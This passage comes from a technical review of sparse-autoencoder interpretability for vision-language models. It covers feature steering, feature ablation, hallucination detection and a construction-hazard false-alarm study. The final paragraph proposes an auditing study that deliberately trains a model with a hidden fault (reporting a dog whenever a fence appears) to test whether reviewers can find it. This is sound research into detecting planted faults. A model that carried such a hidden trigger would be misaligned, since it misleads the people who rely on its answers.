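| Steering CLIP, all patches | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Steering CLIP, object's patches only | CLIP | 0.71 | 0.60 |
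| PatchSAE, object's patches only | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text features, ordinary adapter | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text features, ordinary adapter | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Text features, ordinary adapter | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Text features, VISTA's adapter | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text features, VISTA's adapter | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text features, VISTA's adapter | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |

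With DINOv2, VISTA scored 1.43 on removal, compared with 1.06 for the best method that steers CLIP. On replacement, it scored 1.46, compared with 0.99. Kravets and colleagues report these as gains of 35% and 47%. In removal, almost all of the advantage comes from leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The object disappeared in 96 of 100 cases with VISTA and in 95 with steering CLIP on all patches, but the description stayed free of invented details in 47 cases with VISTA and in only 11 with the other method.

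These comparisons change the encoder and the steering method at the same time. When VISTA also uses CLIP, it scores 0.40 and 0.18, lower than all three methods that steer CLIP itself and lower than an ordinary adapter with the same encoder (0.46 and 0.38). So training the adapter to fit a text dictionary is not enough to make its visual tokens easy to edit.

With the two larger language models, VISTA improved on the ordinary adapter for CLIP, but the scores mostly stayed low. The best was 0.62, for replacement with Gemma 2 9B. Across the nine combinations of encoder and language model, the replacement scores follow nearly the same order as the scores from the earlier location test, in which Kravets and colleagues checked whether a feature is strongest on the object it names.

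| Encoder and language model | Strongest token lies on the object | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Gemma 2 2B | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.261 | 0.18 |
| CLIP, Gemma 2 9B | 0.642 | 0.62 |
| I-JEPA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.702 | 0.81 |
| I-JEPA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 0.91 |
| I-JEPA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.770 | 1.08 |
| DINOv2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.913 | 1.56 |
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 9B | 0.918 | 1.49 |
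| DINOv2, Gemma 2 2B | 0.927 | 1.46 |

A likely reason is that the model can still recognize the cat from patches outside the box. If the evidence for the cat is spread over the whole grid, changing only the patches inside the box leaves much of it in place. This is a serious limit because many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder.

For DINOv2, the improvement over an ordinary adapter is very large in all three language models. This fits Rajaram and colleagues' finding that, in an ordinary LLaVA-NeXT model, directions taken from words steered the visual tokens no better than random directions. But vector length could again explain part of the improvement, because VISTA's penalty favors short visual tokens, and a step of fixed size changes the direction of a short token more. With Llama, where visual tokens tend to be especially long, text features had almost no effect on any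 ordinary adapter, with scores between 0.00 and 0.10. Scaling the step to the length of the visual tokens would test the ordinary adapters more fairly.

After a removal, the model can also still describe an object in the edited patches. When Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. When they removed a bird, it described a fish hanging from the branch. They explain that subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible. Alternatively, the rest of each token may still indicate an object of a certain size and shape, and the model guesses which one. Subtracting a fixed amount could also push the tokens past "no cat" into values that real images never produce. Subtracting each token's actual activation for "cat" would avoid this overshoot.

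Adding "dog" is weaker evidence about normal use, because the direction for "dog" comes from text and might make a language model write about dogs wherever someone adds it. Kravets and colleagues tested this on one picture of a cat on a couch. When they edited the visual tokens for the cat's patches, the model described a dog on the couch with a pillow. When they made the same edit to the words of the prompt, it described a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. So for this picture, only the edit to the visual tokens put the dog in the cat's place.

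### Removing what the model took from the image

Batra and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to remove single features from vision-language models. Their method, MMDiff, starts from the text dictionaries they adapted to three vision-language models. For this experiment they used the versions trained only on text tokens. These tokens come after the image, so they can contain information that attention has copied from it.

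To find features for spatial relations, they first kept those that are active on image inputs and whose directions had rotated the most during the adaptation. They then compared how often each feature fires on questions about spatial relations and on ordinary questions about pictures. If a feature fires on a share p of the tokens, its odds of firing are p/(1 − p). A feature passed if its odds were at least three times as high on spatial questions as on ordinary ones and p was at least five percentage points higher. For example, a feature that fires on 15% of the tokens in spatial questions and 5% in ordinary ones would pass, with an odds ratio of 3.4 and a difference of ten percentage points.

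Such a feature could be responding just to words like "left" in the question. Batra and colleagues therefore replaced the questions with neutral requests, such as one to describe how the items are arranged, and kept only the features that still fired. This left 711 of about one million features for LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 of 416,000 for PaliGemma 2.

They removed a feature by deleting everything that lies along its decoder direction $v$, which has length one:

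$$y \leftarrow y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

They removed the direction v from the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in every layer, so that later layers couldn't restore it. This changes more than setting one activation to zero does. For example, a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with v also loses its component along v. In addition, v comes from one layer's dictionary and could mean something else in other layers.

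The test used yes-or-no statements about where objects are in a photograph. Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. The largest drop was 30.6 points, for a PaliGemma 2 feature connected with "right side of". Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on general questions about pictures, and by less than three points on statements with other relations, such as "wears" or "holds".

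Each feature had its own set of statements, built from the examples that activate it most. A 12-point drop is therefore the effect on the questions where the feature should matter most, and the effect on all spatial questions could be much smaller. The results also cover only the features with the largest drops. This selection exaggerates the average drop, but noise alone can't explain it, since removing random features from the same layers never lowered accuracy by more than two points.

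Batra and colleagues also used PaliGemma 2 to test which parts of the feature selection matter. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they removed features chosen by different rules.

| Rule for choosing features | Spatial statements | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Fires more on spatial questions and also on neutral requests | −14.6 | −24.4 |
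| Fires more on spatial questions, responds to images, rotated | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of these conditions | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the condition on rotation, the method picks directions that the model needs for almost everything. Testing only spatial statements would not have revealed this, so such experiments also need a measure of general accuracy. When Batra and colleagues trained a dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from random starting weights, its top ten candidates fired on every spatial example, and removing them changed nothing. They take this as evidence that training needs to start from the text dictionary. It may also be a weakness of ranking by the odds ratio, which can't separate features that are always active.

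It is less certain how much the selected features depend on the image. Batra and colleagues kept the text the same, replaced the image, and measured how much each feature's average activation fell.

| Features for | Another image | Plain grey | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Harmful content | 4.2% | 21.8% | 8.6% |
| Reading text | 16.6% | 36.8% | 28.7% |

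They conclude that the features respond to the image, since replacing it always lowered the activation. But the spatial features kept about 92% of their activation when the image was plain grey, so most of it must come from the text. The small part that depends on the image could still decide between yes and no. Removing the direction deletes both parts, so accuracy may drop because the model loses what the image shows, or because it loses its representation of the relation in the statement.

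Batra and colleagues intervened only at text positions, so their results concern the information at those positions, including what the model has already taken from the image. The results don't show that the visual tokens contain the same features or that the adapter passes them on.

A separate analysis suggests how information from the image reaches these features. Batra and colleagues compared ordinary runs with runs where they replaced every visual token with the same average vector. They then used gradients to estimate how much each attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, contributed to the difference. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had by far the highest scores. For statements about one object being on top of another, one head in layer 13 attended to the relevant part of the picture, while the lowest-scoring heads did not.

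When Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from a version of PaliGemma 2 that had not yet learned to follow instructions, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the finished model. They infer that the model acquired most of this behavior in the last stage of training. But they had chosen the directions for their effect on the finished model, which makes a large difference more likely. The earlier version may also have had less accuracy to lose.

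Adding features worked less well than removing them. On the earlier version of PaliGemma 2, adding one feature's direction raised accuracy on spatial statements by 2.6 points, and adding all ten raised it by 3.7. An older method that needs no SAE raised it by 9.0 points. It averages the activations on correct examples and on incorrect ones, then adds the difference between the two averages in one layer. Using this method in several layers raised accuracy by 10.8 points. Including the feature's direction as well increased the gain to 12.6, about two points more than the older method alone.

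In tests of reading text in images, removing each of five features from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on the matching kind of question by an average of 16.9 points. These features also lost the most activation when the picture changed, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence that the model had used information from the image. In a test with requests that are harmful only when combined with a picture, removing the top feature in each of six categories lowered the share of harmful responses by 18 to 28 points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points. Some removals made the model produce broken text instead of a refusal, and Batra and colleagues had to filter out these cases afterwards.

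A comparable test of the visual tokens could use two photographs that differ only in whether the mug is to the left or right of the plate. We would swap the activations of a few features between matching patches, leave the rest of each token unchanged, including the part the SAE can't reconstruct, and ask the model which side the mug is on. All the activations would have values that occur in real images. If swapping these features reversed the model's answers, and swapping other features whose activations differ just as much did not, we would have good evidence that the model uses these features to tell where the mug is.

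## Can these features help people find faults in a vision-language model?

Suppose a vision-language model is given a photograph of sheep and its answer mentions a dog. The fault could begin in the image encoder, if a patch of wool activates a dog feature. That feature would then be active on the patch tokens and visual tokens. Or the encoder and adapter could represent only sheep, and the language model could add the dog because sheep and dogs often occur together in its training data. A dog feature would then appear only at text positions, if at all.

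### Encoder, visual token or text position

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) compared these places without an SAE. They gave eight vision-language models 10,000 questions about pictures, and a language model judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. They then trained small networks to predict this verdict from the vision-language model's vectors before it began its answer. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answer without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

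The average AUROC was 0.69 for the encoder's output. In the language model's final layer, it was 0.69 for the last visual token and 0.87 for the last position of the question. The question's last position had the highest AUROC in seven of the eight models, at about 0.90 or more.

The visual tokens may still contain evidence of the dog. They don't depend on the question, so a network that receives only visual tokens must give the same score to "Is there a sheep?" and "Is there a dog?", even if the model gets just one question wrong. A network applied at the end of the question can also learn which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong, without using the picture. It would be fairer to test whether the visual tokens contain evidence of a dog.

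It still makes sense to inspect text positions, as Batra and colleagues did, because Li (2026) found that attention at the last token in the middle layers plays a critical role in combining image and text information.

### A dog feature on a picture of sheep

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE on the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5. On a picture of sheep, the strongest features were for sheep, but a dog feature was also active, and LLaVA's answer wrongly included a dog. Suppressing the dog feature corrected the answer. In another example, a feature for red strawberries was strongly active on a picture of a black apple, and LLaVA's answer described the apple as red.

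Inspection works best in these cases, because the feature's name matches the mistake and changing the feature removes it. But these are selected examples, so a reviewer would also need to know how often the dog feature is active on pictures where LLaVA answers correctly.

Lyu and colleagues make the broader claim that disrupted or stray features of this kind are the main cause of hallucinations. They tested it on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects. Setting each image's characteristic features to zero lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 63.1%, while zeroing random weaker features hardly changed it. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, so we can calculate the error rate for each from the accuracy and F1 score. Most of the added errors were missed objects, not hallucinations. The share of present objects that LLaVA missed rose from about 13% to 50%, while the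 share of absent objects that it reported rose only from about 18% to 24%.

Their method for reducing hallucinations doesn't require anyone to find the faulty feature. It compares the activations z for the original image with the activations z′ for a noisy copy, and strengthens whatever the noise weakened:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \lambda(z - z')$$

The SAE's decoder is linear, so this amounts to adding λ times the difference between two reconstructed vectors. One could do much the same with the original vectors and no SAE, except for one refinement that leaves ten always-active features unchanged. *SHIELD* (2025), a related method without an SAE, uses noise images to estimate which objects the encoder tends to represent wrongly and subtracts these estimates from the visual tokens.

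### Predicting when CLIP will be wrong

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses encoder features to predict mistakes. It studies CLIP and SigLIP, without a language model, as they classify pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The mistakes come from ordinary pictures, pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, and pictures deliberately altered to mislead the model.

Their SAE has 49,152 features and is trained on the encoder's second-to-last layer. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same layer of its own version of CLIP. For each picture, they average every feature's activation over all tokens, keep the 300 highest averages and pass them to a small network that predicts whether the classification is right. They train the SAE first, then the network, then both together, so the labels for right and wrong classifications also change the SAE's features in the last stage.

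The table shows how well several predictors separate right from wrong classifications by CLIP-B/16, measured by AUROC.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on CLIP's original vectors | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| SAE features without the last training stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
| Scores for concepts defined by people (ORCA-R) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.605 |
| Separate network trained on the images (SuperMentor) | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
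| FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

FailSAE did best on all three collections, while ordinary SAE features did worse than SuperMentor on all three. But most of FailSAE's advantage over the original vectors comes from the last stage, and that comparison is uneven because the last stage lets FailSAE adjust a layer with 49,152 units. Ma and colleagues conclude that the sparse decomposition is essential, but to know this we would need to compare it with an equally wide layer that isn't sparse.

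The task may also be easier than finding a false dog in an ordinary photograph of sheep. If most attacked pictures lead to mistakes, a predictor can do well by recognizing the attack, a clue that ordinary photographs don't contain.

The features provide some explanation of CLIP's errors. Of the 1,000 features active on the most pictures, 703 were specific to a class when CLIP was right, and 586 were when it misclassified ordinary pictures. For damaged pictures of sports cars, one of the features that dropped out responds to two-door convertibles. But when Ma and colleagues examined the 2,458 features with the highest average activations, only 25.5% had example images that shared a recognizable class, so a reviewer would often learn that CLIP is probably wrong but not why.

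### Features that accompany wrong answers

Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, looked for hallucination features inside the language model. They asked LLaVA-1.6 10,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. Half of the objects were absent, and GPT-3.5 had chosen these because they were likely to appear in such a scene. For each feature j, they compared how often it was active on correct and on wrong answers:

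$$s_j = f_j^{\text{correct}} - f_j^{\text{wrong}}$$

The feature with the highest score separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93, and the feature most strongly tied to wrong answers reached 0.82. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that control robots, and also finds some features tied to hallucination failures and others to successful runs.

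A feature with an AUROC of 0.93 would still produce many false alarms if hallucinations are rare. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of hallucinations and also flags 20% of correct answers, which is roughly what this AUROC allows. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, the feature flags 45 of them and 190 of the 950 correct answers, so only about one flag in five is right. The flag also doesn't identify the invented object, because the same feature applies to questions about dogs, boats and chairs.

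Park and colleagues didn't compare the feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's original vectors. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, compared their features only with randomly chosen ones. They used Zhang and colleagues' SAE for LLaVA-NeXT and took the vectors from the points where the model wrote the name of a real or an invented object. Their features beat the random ones, but almost any feature chosen using labels should do so.

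Better comparisons exist outside vision-language models. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) trained classifiers on a speech recognizer's original vectors and on SAE features. The SAE features preserved the difference between hallucinated and normal output and sometimes made it clearer, and 50 to 100 of them were enough. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that 100 features detected hallucinations in text models better than HaloScope, a detector that uses the original vectors. These results are encouraging, but it is still unclear whether SAE features beat a probe at finding invented objects in pictures. The networks of Kogilathota and colleagues scored up to 0.93 without an SAE, although on different questions.

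Both teams also used their features to reduce hallucinations. Park and colleagues add the direction of the feature that accompanies correct answers. Hua and colleagues add such a direction to the visual tokens and subtract the direction associated with invented objects from the text tokens the model has already generated. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. The last column shows the same study's best result without an SAE.

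| Study | Model | Ordinary | With SAE features | Best without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Hua and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
| Hua and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6 | 25.2 | 27.2 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2 | 21.4 | 26.8 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0 | 20.2 | not tested |

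Methods using SAE features did better in three of the five comparisons. The attention-adjusting method that beat Park and colleagues' method on LLaVA-NeXT did much worse than theirs on a broader test of hallucination. Adding Lyu and colleagues' method to the best competing method improved its result from 49.6% to 48.2% (lower is better). Methods without SAEs are also improving. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *REVIS* that steering along a direction for visual information produced about 19% less object hallucination than earlier methods.

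The gains are much smaller on yes-or-no questions. On the hardest part of POPE, Park and colleagues raised LLaVA-1.6's F1 score only from 86.3 to 86.5. A model can also avoid false objects in captions by saying less about the picture. With Hua and colleagues' method, LLaVA-NeXT's captions stayed about the same length, but on another benchmark GPT-4o's rating of the detail in its answers fell from 6.03 to 5.27.

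The effect also may not depend much on what a feature means. Hua and colleagues took their directions from LLaVA-NeXT and used them in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, whose language models have different weights. Hallucinations in captions fell in all three models, although we have no reason to expect the same direction to represent the same thing in each. Hallucinations rose when the team reversed the directions, so the sign matters, but only a comparison with random directions of the same length could show whether these particular directions work better than others.

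*NeuronEye* (2026) points out that both methods choose their features in advance and use the same ones for every question. *NeuronEye* instead selects groups of visual features that fit the question and activates them in particular patches. This is closer to what a reviewer of the sheep picture would want, because the relevant features there are those for dogs.

### A worker far from the excavator

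Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied a fault with more serious consequences, false warnings that an excavator could hit a worker. Both are in the picture, but the worker is not in danger. The study is one of the few that use a dictionary on the adapter's output.

Zhou made 355 pairs of construction scenes by pasting the same worker close to an excavator in one picture and far away in the other. The models had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered HAZARD for 85% of the near scenes and 76% of the far ones, but for only 11% of the same scenes without a worker. InternVL3.5-8B answered HAZARD every time.

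Zhou then trained SAEs with 32 active features at five places in Qwen: a late layer of the image encoder, the adapter's output, and layers 0, 15 and 21 of the language model. Their FVU was between 0.16 and 0.21. The table compares the best single feature for each property with a linear probe on the original vectors, again by AUROC.

| Property | Place | Best single feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
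| Excavator present | Image encoder | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker present | Adapter's output | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Worker near or far | Language model, layer 21 | 0.548 | 0.823 |

Single features tracked the two objects fairly well, but none distinguished near from far much better than chance. Zhou concludes that the model spreads the relation over many features, but the relation could also be in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe trained on all of the SAE's activations together would separate these explanations.

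The probe results also suggest where the fault arises. Probes separated near from far with an AUROC of at most about 0.70 in the image encoder, rising to 0.82 in layer 21 of the language model. The model's answer separated them with an AUROC of only 0.68. So the adapter doesn't seem to have removed the information about distance, and the language model made it easier to read, but little of it was used in the answer.

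To measure what the answer does depend on, Zhou used the margin m, the model's score for HAZARD minus its score for SAFE:

$$C = m_{\text{far}} - m_{\text{no worker}} \qquad\qquad R = m_{\text{near}} - m_{\text{far}}$$

C is the effect of adding a distant worker, and R is the effect of moving that worker close to the machine. C was 1.48 and R was 0.62 in Qwen, while C was 3.26 and R was 1.03 in InternVL. The presence of both objects therefore had 2.4 times as much effect as the distance between them in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL.

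In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the probes correctly detected the worker, the excavator and the distance. Swapping the vectors at the last position of the prompt between near and far scenes reversed the difference in the margin at every late layer. At those layers, that text position holds the information that decides between the two answers. Someone who inspected only the adapter's output would find correct features for a worker and an excavator but no sign of the fault.

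Zhou found no direction, neuron or group of attention heads whose removal eliminated only the false alarms. It did help to steer Qwen away from HAZARD only when a probe indicated that the worker was far away. This raised the share of far scenes that Qwen classified as safe to 58%, compared with 36% for moving the threshold to match the same rate of detected hazards. But the probe was trained on the edited pictures, and its AUROC on unedited photographs was only 0.52. It may have relied on cues that exist only in scenes with a single pasted worker. The pasted workers also weren't always easy to recognize. When Zhou asked directly whether a worker was visible, Qwen said yes for only 62% of the edited scenes.

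### When the list looks clean

If a reviewer receives the named features for the sheep picture and finds sheep, grass and a fence but no dog, the model's answer could still mention a dog that isn't in the picture.

A feature may be active without having a useful name. Three quarters of the strong features that Ma and colleagues examined had no recognizable class, and very few descriptions of MAIRA-2's features predicted their activations well. A reviewer who skips features without useful names therefore misses most of the dictionary. Showing only the strongest features makes this worse, because the ten always-active features that Lyu and colleagues found take up half of every image's top 20 and give no information specific to that image.

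The evidence for a dog may also lie in the part of the vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. In Zhou's SAEs, this part held 16 to 21% of the variance. The SAE doesn't break this part into features, so a list of features doesn't show what it contains.

The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. Rajaram and colleagues note that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its training data. Zhou's training images included about 10,000 construction photographs and 3,000 pictures from an excavator collection. A dictionary trained only on everyday photographs might represent an excavator with features for trucks, yellow paint and soil. The reviewer would not be able to tell from the list that a more specific feature was missing.

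A correct list can also omit how its entries relate to one another. For example, "worker" and "excavator" could describe either a dangerous scene or a safe one. The reviewer would have to move the worker and see whether the model's answer changes, as Zhou did.

Probes avoid some of these problems because they use the whole vector, but they need labelled examples of a fault that someone already suspects. A list of features can suggest faults that nobody thought to label, as SpLiCE's words did for the class "woman" in CIFAR100. A sensible procedure is to use features to identify a possible fault, then test for it with edited pictures and a probe.

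None of these studies measured whether people find more faults when they use the features. A study could train a model to report a dog whenever a picture contains a fence, then give one group of reviewers the model's feature lists and another group only its pictures and answers. It would then count how many reviewers in each group find the fault, and how many in the first group wrongly conclude that the model works correctly.
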